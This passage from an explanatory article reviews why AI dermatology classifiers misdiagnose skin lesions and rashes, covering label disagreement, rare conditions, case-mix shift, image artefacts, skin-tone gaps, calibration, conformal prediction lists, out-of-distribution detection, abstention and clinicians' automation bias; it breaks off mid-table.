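The dermatologists reached a usable majority diagnosis on 152 of the hard images and were right on 45 of them, or 29.6 percent. Many of these images were melanomas, and the dermatologists often answered "melanoma", so random answers in the same proportions would have been right about 23.1 percent of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.296 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231), or 0.08. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction to more than two people.

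The dermatologists recognised 31 of 58 melanomas that every network had missed, which suggests that those images held some useful information. But they also called 35 percent of the other hard images melanoma, which means that much of their success came from caution. They mistook 18 of the 58 melanomas for moles.

The comparison makes the hard images seem more unusual than they are, because the control images were easier than average. Wrong labels could also make both networks and dermatologists seem less accurate than they are. Cino and colleagues could trace the label's source for 254 hard images, of which 245 had a tissue diagnosis. Simple labelling mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain much, although pathologists also disagree about difficult lesions.

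Image quality appears to be a smaller cause of the shared failures than the "primary driver" described in the paper's abstract. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. Even if all 18 were in the hard group, they would make up less than a tenth of it. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract and attributes the errors only partly to image quality. An automatic blur filter could remove 83 percent of the images the dermatologists had rejected, but it would also discard 37 percent of the good ones.

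The 823 images are about 3 percent of the collection. Each network alone probably misclassified several times that many, so most of its mistakes were on images that at least one other network got right. Averaging the networks' answers raised balanced accuracy to 87.5 percent, from 85.4 percent for the best single network.

Different rashes also share visible signs. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 20,411 records, mostly of inflammatory conditions, and described each by 48 visible features such as redness and scale. To estimate the best score these features allow, they trained and tested a model on the same records. It scored only 0.56 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked the true members of each of nine disease groups above other records. Some records with identical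 features must therefore belong to different groups.

A list of features is a crude description, though. A model using the images did somewhat better than one using the features. For two of the four sources, a language model also extracted the features from written descriptions, and any feature a description left out counted as absent.

Sharper photographs would resolve some of these confusions. The ambiguous cases would remain even with more photographs of the same kind, so a doctor needs other evidence to resolve them, such as a biopsy or a skin scraping.

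### Experts may disagree about the label

A network learns from the labels people give it. If dermatologists call a certain kind of rash eczema in 60 cases out of 100 and psoriasis in the other 40, the best a network can do is give eczema a probability of 0.6 and psoriasis 0.4. A tool that reports only the most likely label will show "eczema" for every such rash.

Disagreement among dermatologists also distorts the test results. Researchers often treat the majority diagnosis as the correct answer. If three dermatologists diagnose eczema and two diagnose psoriasis, a model that answers "psoriasis" is marked wrong. A model that is certain of eczema scores as well as one that gives it a 60 percent probability, matching the vote.

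In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much disagreement among experts a majority vote can hide. They assume that if a share *p* of experts picks the majority answer, another expert with similar training will pick it with probability *p*. Measured against the majority answer, that expert's expected accuracy is therefore *p*, compared with 50% for random guessing between two answers.

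| Experts who give the majority answer | Another expert's expected accuracy | Coin flip's expected accuracy | Chance that the expert gets at least 80 of 100 cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | About 1 in 60,000 |

When experts split 60 to 40 between two diagnoses, a good doctor would match the majority answer about 60% of the time, and a random guess would match it 50% of the time. A test with many such cases can therefore make a weak model look almost as accurate as a specialist.

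Elangovan and colleagues checked their reasoning on chest X-rays and cite earlier work by Stutz and colleagues, who found that ignoring disagreement makes dermatology models look better than they are. The same effect appears in data from *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024), which tested a model on cases that a Stanford dermatologist had assessed remotely. A separate panel of three dermatologists set the correct answer, which had to appear among the first three suggestions.

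| Panel's opinions | Clinic photos: model | Clinic photos: Stanford dermatologist | Patients' photos: model | Patients' photos: Stanford dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

On clinic photographs, the dermatologist outscored the model by ten points when the panel was unanimous, but had no lead when its members disagreed. On patients' own photographs, the dermatologist's lead fell from 23 points to 11 when the panel disagreed. Anyone who tested the model only on disputed clinic cases would have concluded that it was as good as a dermatologist.

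One way to score models more fairly is to keep each rater's vote. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) count an image that six out of ten raters called positive as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. They tried this on skin lesions that groups of students had rated for asymmetry, border and colour. Scores fell and the ranking of four networks changed, and an older design ranked first for border and colour. The rankings also varied less when the researchers resampled the votes. The students rated visible features, so the effect on the ranking of diagnostic models could be larger or smaller.

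The method works only if the published dataset includes each rater's answer, and the one Dolphin and Knowles used does not.

Collecting more opinions shows how much experts disagree, but not which diagnosis is correct. Tests such as a biopsy or a skin scraping can settle many cases.

### The condition may be rare or missing from the training data

A classifier can choose only from a fixed list of conditions. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a large public archive of dermoscopy images, held a competition that tested what happens when the true condition isn't on the list. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. Teams trained their algorithms on 25,331 images of eight conditions. The 8,238 test images also included scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections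 and other conditions that weren't in the training images, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026), 2,047 test images belonged in that category.

The 25 best algorithms put 11 percent of the unfamiliar images in the ninth category, about the same as random guessing among nine categories. They classified 47 percent as malignant, and basal cell carcinoma was the most common diagnosis. Basal cell carcinomas are often pink, as are scars and inflamed skin, so the algorithms apparently chose the listed condition with the closest colour. Acting on these diagnoses would lead to many needless biopsies.

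The winning team had added its own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to the training data, but its algorithm recognised only 1.6 percent of the unfamiliar images. In a separate comparison, 18 dermatologists recognised only 26 percent of unfamiliar images, and the algorithms recognised 6 percent.

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in a network trained only on images of moles and melanomas. The network gave seborrheic and actinic keratoses melanoma scores about as high as those it gave real melanomas.

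Accuracy can also be lower for conditions on the list if the training data contain few examples of them. Training reduces the total error, and improving on common conditions usually reduces it more than improving on rare ones. More than half of the ISIC training images showed moles. The table gives average results for the 25 best algorithms.

| True condition | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
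|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 82% | Actinic keratosis (5%) |
| Mole | 81% | Melanoma (8%) |
| Melanoma | 70% | Mole (14%) |
| Dermatofibroma | 67% | Basal cell carcinoma (9%) |
| Blood-vessel growth | 60% | Basal cell carcinoma (17%) |
| Benign keratosis | 55% | Melanoma (11%) |
| Actinic keratosis | 51% | Benign keratosis (16%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 48% | Basal cell carcinoma (19%) |

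Rarity explains only part of this pattern. Dermatofibromas and blood-vessel growths had fewer than 300 training images each, yet the algorithms recognised them more often than actinic keratoses or squamous cell carcinomas, probably because the first two look more distinctive.

The errors also differ in how much harm they could do. A patient whose squamous cell carcinoma is labeled basal cell carcinoma would still see a specialist. But the algorithms labeled 10 percent of squamous cell carcinomas as benign keratosis and 14 percent of melanomas as moles, and those patients might go home without seeing one.

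The 2026 comparison by Anriot and colleagues mixed rare lesions with other difficulties, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect of rarity.

More data can remove this cause of error for any condition if researchers can collect enough cases. Some conditions will always be missing from the data, so a tool also needs to be able to return no diagnosis.

### The mix of conditions may change

As the breast-imaging example showed, a model's probabilities depend on how common each condition was where it was developed. Suppose a network's training data contain nine cases of eczema for every case of ringworm, and it then meets a rash whose appearance is three times as common in ringworm as in eczema. The odds of ringworm are

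(ringworm cases / eczema cases) × 3 = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

If eczema is nine times as common as ringworm in a network's training images, and a rash's appearance is three times as likely with ringworm as with eczema, the network will give ringworm a probability of about 25 percent and label the rash as eczema. In a clinic where the two diseases are equally common, the same rash has a 75 percent probability of being ringworm, but the network will still label it as eczema unless someone adjusts it.

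Rikhye and colleagues found this kind of mismatch at Stanford. Their model's training data had more acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles, while the Stanford cases included more infections, such as ringworm and shingles. On new cases from sources like those in the training data, the model's first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis 83 percent of the time. At Stanford the figure was 74 percent for photographs taken by clinicians and 71 percent for those taken by patients. When the researchers selected Stanford cases to match the mix of conditions in the training data, these figures rose to 84 and 79 percent.

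The model did about equally well on both kinds of photograph, so patients' poorer photography doesn't seem to explain the drop. But these patients had gone to a doctor, who then asked a dermatologist for advice. People who photograph a spot at home out of curiosity probably have yet another mix of conditions, with more that need no treatment.

A network can also learn which diagnosis usually comes from a particular source. If nearly every picture from one camera shows a mole, the network may guess "mole" for any image that looks as if it came from that camera. In one group of images from the ISIC competition, the 25 best algorithms recognised 99 percent of the moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think this happened because the proportions of moles and melanomas differed between sources.

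Local data can fix much of the problem. At Stanford, rescaling the model's scores to suit the local mix of conditions improved accuracy by 4 points for clinicians' photographs and 8 points for patients' photographs. The researchers then added some Stanford cases to the training data, favouring conditions that the model had rarely seen. Accuracy on the remaining cases improved by about 13 points for both kinds of photograph. Retraining only the last layer of the network worked about as well as retraining all of it, and needs much less computing. A clinic might have to repeat the adjustment, since some skin diseases are more common in certain seasons.

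Settings differ in more than case mix. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled studies of how often AI tools give a diseased lesion a higher score than a harmless one. The tools did so 90 percent of the time in specialist clinics, 85 percent in community care and 81 percent with smartphones. The patients, cameras and photographers all differ between these settings, so the pooled figures don't show which difference matters most.

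### Small changes in the photograph can change the answer

Doctors often take several photographs of a lesion at one visit. Young and colleagues gave sets of these photographs to a network that was as good as dermatologists at telling melanomas from moles. For 24 of 79 lesions, the network gave conflicting answers for different photographs of the same lesion.

They also rotated and flipped single photographs and changed the brightness and contrast. These edits led to wrong answers for 6.5 to 22 percent of lesions, depending on the collection. The typical change in the probability of melanoma was 1.4 percentage points, but a cut-off can turn a small change into a different decision. With the study's cut-off of 20.9 percent, a lesion that scores 20 percent in one photograph and 22 percent in the next goes from "mole" to "melanoma". Averaging the answers for several edited copies of each picture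 did not make the network better at separating melanomas from moles.

These networks date from 2021, and models trained on more varied photographs may be more consistent. Rikhye and colleagues' model performed fairly well despite differences in image quality. Its errors were clearly linked to only one image problem, clothing or background that took up much of the frame.

Features of the lesion and marks on the skin can affect a model's accuracy more than lighting does. The table shows how often the 25 best algorithms in the ISIC competition were correct with and without some of these features and marks.

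| Lesion and feature | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mole with crust | 82% | 35% |
| Melanoma with crust | 70% | 83% |
| Melanoma with pen marks in the image | 71% | 53% |
| Actinic keratosis with hair over it | 56% | 36% |
| Mole with no brown pigment | 83% | 35% |
| Melanoma with no brown pigment | 71% | 46% |

Moles rarely have a crust, so algorithms tend not to classify crusted lesions as moles. This causes errors with scratched moles but helps avoid mistaking melanomas for moles. Algorithms often classified moles and melanomas without pigment as basal cell carcinoma, probably because these lesions are pink. A melanoma misclassified this way would at least lead to a biopsy.

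Pen marks are more worrying, because doctors draw them on lesions they plan to remove. The algorithms misclassified 23 percent of the melanomas with pen marks as moles, compared with 13 percent of those without. Young and colleagues cite a study in which ink had the opposite effect, making a network flag harmless lesions more often. The ISIC figures compare different lesions, so something other than the ink may explain part of the gap. Young's edits are better evidence of cause and effect, because each one changed a single photograph and left the lesion the same.

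A doctor can prevent much of the confusion caused by poor images by wiping off ink, moving hair aside and taking a second photograph if the first gives a borderline score. This is harder at home because phone pictures vary in lighting, background, distance and hardware (*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, 2026). A melanoma without pigment looks pink however good the camera is, so models need more training examples of such lesions.

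### Darker skin is under-represented

Most large collections of skin images show mainly light skin. Inflammation that looks red on light skin can look purple, brown or grey on dark skin, so a network that relies on redness may miss it. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, and a larger share of their melanomas are on the palms, soles or nails, where models also do badly.

Researchers usually describe skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). Tjiu and Lu found six studies that reported results separately for lighter and darker skin. Given one diseased lesion and one harmless one, the tools ranked the diseased lesion higher 89 percent of the time for types I to III and 82 percent of the time for types IV to VI.

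The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Types IV to VI range from light brown to very dark skin, so the gap for the darkest tones could be much larger than the pooled average. Tjiu and Lu's method allowed them to infer unrecorded skin tone from a study's country, although they limited this comparison to studies with results they could verify for each group. The review covers single lesions, mainly possible cancers, so it provides little evidence about rashes, where differences in the appearance of inflammation probably matter most. It also doesn't report which conditions the tools confused.

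Individual studies often include too few people with dark skin to fill these gaps. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and errors, but only 63 of the 1,480 patients with a recorded skin type had type V or VI. A moderate difference could easily go unnoticed in a group that small. In Dolphin and Knowles' sample, only about 18 people (23 percent) reported one of these types.

More images of darker skin would probably narrow the gap, if the labels are good. Cino and colleagues note that doctors, too, are more accurate on the skin types they know best. If dermatologists who seldom treat dark skin label the new images, a model could learn their mistakes. Using biopsy results as labels would avoid much of this problem for growths, but most rashes have no equally simple check.

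### What the photograph leaves out

A single photograph does not show how a lesion feels or how it has changed. A dermatologist can learn both in person by touching the lesion and questioning the patient. Actinic keratosis, for example, is often easier to feel than to see because its surface is rough.

Giving models a few basic facts about the patient has helped only a little. In the ISIC competition, average balanced accuracy was 50 percent for algorithms that used only images and 56 percent for those that also used age, sex and the location of the lesion. Only 16 of the 64 teams entered the contest that included these facts, so the improvement may partly reflect which teams took part. Combalia and colleagues suggest that an image may already show some of the same information. Sun damage around a lesion, for instance, is a clue to the patient's age.

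Cino and colleagues found that adding age, sex and body site to their best combination of networks did not improve balanced accuracy, which stayed at about 89 percent. They had filled in missing details with the most common value for the patient's true disease, which reveals part of the diagnosis and should have made the details look more useful than they are. The dermatologists in the same study saw patient details next to each hard image and still did little better than chance. Dolphin and Knowles found mixed results for chatbots.

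Age, sex and body site are among the least informative things a doctor could ask about. Asking about things the picture doesn't show may be more useful, such as whether a steroid cream made the rash spread. The patient's history helped the 2019 system by Liu, Jain and colleagues, and data from the German melanoma registry suggest that change over time is also useful.

None of these experiments measured how much a model's answers would improve with information from touch or about changes over time. Cino and colleagues call examination by touch essential but did not test it. Software could compare photographs taken months apart or ask the patient about changes, but someone has to examine a lesion by touch to find out whether it is rough or hard.

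## Can a model tell when it is unsure?

When a photograph doesn't settle the diagnosis, a tool would do better to attach a probability, list several conditions, or abstain than to name just one condition. Abstaining means giving no diagnosis and passing the case to a person. All three options depend on the model being less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Chatbots' confidence ratings hardly vary, so they do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, but image classifiers produce more useful confidence scores.

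### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort test cases into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all cases in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of zero. Models with similar accuracy can have quite different calibration errors. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, tested several ways of separating malignant from other lesions on 5,920 images. Averaging the answers of five networks gave 92.6 percent accuracy, and running one network five times, with random connections switched off each time, gave 92.7 percent. The calibration error was 1.3 percentage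 points for the first method and 5.7 for the second, which was overconfident.

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one constant before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not which label it rates most likely. In *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026), temperature scaling cut the calibration error on HAM10000 from 5.18 to 0.91 percent.

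Calibration error is an average, so even when it is very small, large errors in opposite directions can be cancelling out. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 rashes a confidence of 80 percent.

| What the rash could be | Rashes | Model correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema or psoriasis | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Eczema or ringworm | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The model's overall calibration error is zero, so temperature scaling cannot reduce it. But when the choice is between eczema and ringworm, the model is wrong twice as often as its confidence implies. A developer would find this only by checking calibration separately for each pair of similar conditions.

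Calibration also doesn't measure whether a model can tell patients apart. Humpherys and Jones point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it ignored the patient and always reported how common each condition is. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, this model would give every lesion a 6.5 percent chance of cancer, which wouldn't help a doctor choose whom to biopsy.

They add that calibrating a model's confidence in its top diagnosis doesn't calibrate the probabilities it gives the others. A model could be right about nine in ten of the lesions it calls moles with 90 percent confidence, but give those lesions a 1 percent chance of melanoma when the true figure is 5 percent. At the 50-to-1 harm ratio used earlier, that error would lead to a patient being discharged instead of having a biopsy.

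### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of conditions with a guaranteed chance of containing the true one. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, describe a common version:

1. Collect *n* cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
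2. For each case, record the probability that the model gave to the correct condition.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, *α*, and sort the recorded probabilities from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the value in position *α*(*n* + 1), rounded down.
4. For a new patient, return every condition with a probability at or above the cut-off.

Suppose a clinic has 19 rashes with known diagnoses and accepts an error rate of 10 percent. The position is 0.10 × (19 + 1) = 2, so the cut-off is the second-lowest probability. If the two lowest are 0.07 and 0.15, the cut-off is 0.15.

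| Condition | Probability for a new rash | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.55 | Yes |
| Ringworm | 0.30 | Yes |
| Psoriasis | 0.10 | No |
| Everything else | 0.05 | No |

The tool returns "eczema, ringworm". This is useful because a doctor can tell the two apart with a skin scraping before prescribing a steroid. For a rash with a 0.90 probability of eczema, the tool would return only "eczema".

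### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is

P(the true condition is on the list) ≥ 1 − *α*

If no two calibration cases have the same score, the probability is also at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1). With 19 calibration cases and a 10 percent error rate, it therefore lies between 90 and 95 percent. These bounds hold however bad the model is, although a bad model produces longer lists.

The probability is an average over all the patients who might come in and all the calibration sets the clinic might have collected. A clinic has only one calibration set, and a small one can be unrepresentative by chance. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) reports an experiment on tissue images that measured coverage, the share of cases whose list contains the correct answer. Coverage was below 85 percent for 19 percent of calibration sets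 with 10 cases, and this problem disappeared only with sets of 200.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular condition. Suppose a clinic sees 900 harmless lesions and 100 melanomas. If the list includes the correct diagnosis for 846 of the harmless lesions and 54 of the melanomas, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, but 46 patients with melanoma get a list that doesn't include it.

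Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this kind of imbalance on HAM10000. They calibrated with 500 images, and overall coverage met the target. But coverage was above the target for moles and below it for melanoma and the other five conditions. Common conditions make up most of the calibration set, so they largely determine the cut-off.

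The calibration cases must also resemble the new patients, both in how their images look and in how common each condition is. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tissue-slide model to slides from other hospitals, coverage fell below the guaranteed level. The guarantee also failed when only the proportions of cancerous and healthy tissue changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored it, but each new setting would need its own labelled cases.

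A model's list of possible answers is least reliable when the model is confident and wrong. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) showed this on large collections of everyday photographs and found that temperature scaling did not remove the problem. The paper's method adjusts the cut-off according to whether an image lies closer to training examples of the predicted class or to those of another class. On photographs of skin conditions, it improved coverage across skin types without using the patient's skin type.

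### A separate cut-off for each condition

A more direct remedy is to calibrate each condition separately. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets out the method for two classes, and it works the same way for more. The cut-off for melanoma comes only from melanomas in the calibration set, and melanoma goes on the list whenever its probability reaches that cut-off. The guarantee becomes

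P(melanoma is on the list, given that the lesion is a melanoma) ≥ 1 − *α*

This guarantee is about sensitivity, and higher sensitivity usually means more false alarms. A tool that built its lists from the PROVE-AI algorithm's scores and cut-off would have listed melanoma for six in ten of the lesions that weren't melanoma.

Coverage is also harder to guarantee for rare conditions. Under the formula for the cut-off, guaranteeing 95 percent coverage for a condition requires at least 19 calibration cases of it, and 99 percent requires at least 99. With fewer cases, the tool can guarantee that coverage only by putting the condition on every list. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) used 23,254 ISIC images, of which only 239 showed a dermatofibroma, so a random calibration set of 500 would contain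 about five.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which uses plant identification as its example, describes an unavoidable trade-off between keeping lists short and covering every rare class well. It proposes a compromise that adjusts each probability for how common the class is. For skin disease, a developer could reasonably use separate cut-offs only for must-not-miss conditions and accept lower coverage of harmless ones. Mehrtens and colleagues also object that a developer with enough cases to calibrate every condition might do better to train the model on them.

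### When dermatologists dispute the diagnosis

Conformal prediction treats the diagnoses in the calibration set as correct. If two dermatologists diagnose eczema and a third diagnoses ringworm, a majority vote makes eczema the label. The possibility of ringworm then has no effect on the cut-off, so the resulting lists of diagnoses can be too short.

Stutz and colleagues keep the minority opinions. They convert the dermatologists' ranked lists into weights, which in this example would be two thirds for eczema and one third for ringworm. For each calibration case, they then draw ten labels at random, using that case's weights as the probabilities, so about three of the ten labels in this example would be ringworm. They set the cut-off using all the drawn labels together.

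The test of the method used 1,949 cases with 419 possible conditions, taken from the data for Liu, Jain and colleagues' 2019 system. The target was 73 percent coverage, close to the model's top-3 accuracy. Lists based on majority-vote labels covered only 62 percent of the dermatologists' weighted opinions and could omit melanoma even when dermatologists had named it. The new method reached the target, but the average list grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

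The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this result. If one label is drawn per case, the guaranteed coverage is the usual 1 − *α*. If several are drawn, Stutz and colleagues could prove only 1 − 2*α*, which is 46 percent here, although measured coverage stayed close to 73 percent. A correction that sets aside part of the calibration data brings the guarantee close to 1 − *α*.

Either way, the promise concerns what dermatologists would say. If all of them mistake a case of ringworm for eczema, ringworm gets no weight.

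### Does a ranked list solve the problem?

When a model's first answer is wrong, a list of possible diagnoses can still include the right one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a squamous cell carcinoma that their model named as basal cell carcinoma, with a probability of 43.9 percent for basal cell carcinoma and 42.5 percent for squamous cell carcinoma. Both were on the list, so a doctor would have considered the correct diagnosis. In another example, the list for a harmless dermatofibroma contained basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, but not dermatofibroma.

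The lists for the ISIC images were short, but the coverage target was only 80 percent, which allows one list in five to omit the true condition. Lists get longer when a tool includes more conditions or the coverage target is higher. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, tested lists on ordinary photographs from the Fitzpatrick collection, which includes 114 conditions.

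| Experiment | Possible conditions | Target coverage | Conditions on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, ISIC images | 8 | 80% | Mostly 1 or 2 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Korean hospital images | 12 | 80% | Mostly several |
| Stutz and colleagues, disputed labels | 419 | 73% | 4.57 on average |
| Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, Fitzpatrick photographs | 114 | 90% | Many lists of 10 to 49 |

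A list of 20 conditions very likely includes something dangerous, but it gives a general practitioner little help in deciding what to do next. In one of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues' examples, the standard list for a squamous cell carcinoma had nine entries, some benign, some malignant and some that weren't growths. The list included the correct diagnosis, but a doctor couldn't tell from it whether to discharge the patient or take a biopsy.

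Coverage alone doesn't reveal this weakness. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two imaginary tools that classify lesions as benign or malignant, both with 90 percent coverage. One gives a single correct answer in 80 percent of cases, a single wrong answer in 10 percent, and "benign or malignant" in the rest. The other answers "benign or malignant" 90 percent of the time and is wrong the other 10 percent. When the researchers grouped the seven HAM10000 conditions into benign and malignant, most of the lists contained both groups if high coverage was required. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* similarly finds that, for images of cervical cells, judging lists by coverage overstates their value because it ignores unlikely extra entries.

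*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) uses a more practical pair of tests. If a patient has one of 11 malignant skin conditions, the tool's list of possible conditions must include the true one. For everyone else, the list must include none of the 11. A tool that lists every condition for every patient would always pass the first test and fail the second.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues try to make lists easier to act on by penalising those that mix distant branches of a disease tree. For the same squamous cell carcinoma, their method returned five conditions, all malignant. The average coverage guarantee still holds, but if the photograph is also compatible with a benign growth, a list of five cancers makes the case look clearer than it is. A penalty based on whether the listed conditions need different actions would be more useful than one based on their place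 in the tree.

Short lists can also leave out a dangerous condition, as in the earlier top-three example. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because the cut-off is set to meet a coverage target, regardless of how harmful it would be to miss a condition. With the worked example's cut-off of 0.15, the list for a lesion with a 10 percent chance of melanoma would leave out melanoma. A ranked list is therefore a good prompt for further tests when it is short and its entries can be told apart, but it is a poor basis for discharge.

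### Conditions the model has never seen

A model's list of possible diagnoses cannot include a condition that the model has no label for. To catch such cases, developers add a detector that scores how much an image differs from the training images and rejects it if the score is above a cut-off. The best algorithms in the 2019 ISIC competition rarely recognised that a condition was unfamiliar, and later detectors still miss many such cases.

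*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports tests of a detector on two collections of skin images. With the cut-off set to accept 95 percent of images of conditions the model covers, the best version of the detector also accepted 74 percent of images of conditions it doesn't cover in the first collection and 56 percent in the second. If 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had a condition the model doesn't cover, a detector with the 74 percent rate would catch about 13 of them and miss 37. It would also reject about 48 patients whose conditions the model does cover.

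How well a detector performs also depends on what makes an image unfamiliar. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, some of them on skin images with ink marks or colour charts that the models had not seen in training. Most did better when the mark was similar in colour to a lesion. One widely used detector scored 31.5 percent higher on red ink than on black. Recolouring the charts in the same photographs confirmed that colour was responsible. The study tested marks rather than diseases, but the result suggests that a detector that works on one kind of unfamiliar image may fail on another.

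Detectors can also fail when the camera changes. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, tested eight detectors on a mixture of dermoscopy images, which the model had learned to classify, and smartphone photographs. Given one of each, most of the detectors rated the smartphone photograph as more unusual only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The test was unusually hard because the training had deliberately taught the model to ignore differences between the two sources. Even so, a simple classifier trained on the same internal data ranked the two kinds of image correctly 72 to 81 percent of the time. Training such a classifier requires examples of the unfamiliar images, which a developer won't have for an unexpected disease.

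### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Abstention works better for familiar conditions. Koole and colleagues ranked their test images by uncertainty, using a measure called entropy that is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. The average of five networks had an error rate of 7.4 percent across all the images, and 2.5 percent after the most uncertain fifth were set aside. For 1,000 lesions, those rates would mean 74 errors if the model classified them all, or 20 errors among the 800 that remained after the most uncertain 200 were set aside.

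| | Model decides | Person decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer right | 780 | 146 | 926 |
| Model's answer wrong | 20 | 54 | 74 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The referred fifth contains 54 of the 74 errors, or almost three quarters, while a random fifth would contain only about 15. But a clinician has to review 200 lesions to have a chance of correcting those 54 errors, which are likely to be hard cases for people too. In Cino and colleagues' study, the images that every network misclassified were also hard for dermatologists.

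The choice of method made little difference to which images ranked as most uncertain. All the methods gave higher uncertainty, on average, to 3,289 lesions that the image archive had recorded as indeterminate. But the test images came from the same sources as the training images. They also included no malignant lesions on the darkest skin type and only three to six on each of the next two, so the results can't show whether abstention would protect patients with dark skin.

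Some studies use conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible diagnoses for each case, to decide when a model should abstain. They accept the model's answer only when the list has a single entry. Mehrtens and colleagues warn against this because the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to single-entry lists considered separately. They recommend using separate cases to choose a confidence cut-off above which accuracy meets a target with high probability. This accuracy is still averaged over all conditions, so a model could meet the target while missing melanomas.

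Published error rates for models that abstain usually don't separate missed cancers from false alarms either. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* is an exception. The 10 melanomas mentioned earlier, which its classifier labeled as moles, were the ones left after the researchers had filtered out the uncertain images. If a clinic had used this filter to decide which patients a doctor should see, the patients with these melanomas could have been sent home without seeing one.

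Koole and colleagues found the same weakness more generally. For each method, they counted how many of the other four methods got each image wrong. Uncertainty rose with that number at first but fell for the images that all four got wrong, where overconfidence was greatest. Abstention catches lesions that look ambiguous but misses those that look convincingly like something else. Referring a few more cases wouldn't solve this, because the misleading lesions aren't the ones with the next-highest uncertainty.

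One possible cause is a misleading cue in the picture, like the pen marks described earlier. Koole and colleagues noticed that almost all the non-malignant lesions with very low uncertainty had a measurement marker beside them, though they didn't test the marker's effect. If the model treats the marker as a sign that a lesion is harmless, it could confidently label a melanoma non-malignant because there is a marker beside it.

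## Do doctors and patients notice a plausible wrong suggestion?

People often say that a doctor makes the final decision and will catch a tool's confident errors. Researchers have tested this by mixing wrong suggestions with correct ones and recording how often people change their minds.

### Overturned judgements and confirmed mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. In diagnosis, this means accepting a machine's wrong suggestion over one's own correct judgement.

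A wrong suggestion can also confirm a mistake that the doctor has already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, and its estimate sometimes matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate. The match reinforced the error, which went uncorrected. This effect is called false confirmation.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI rating and could revise their own. The dermatologists knew the AI was right about 80 percent of the time, but not which five of its ratings were wrong.

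| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |
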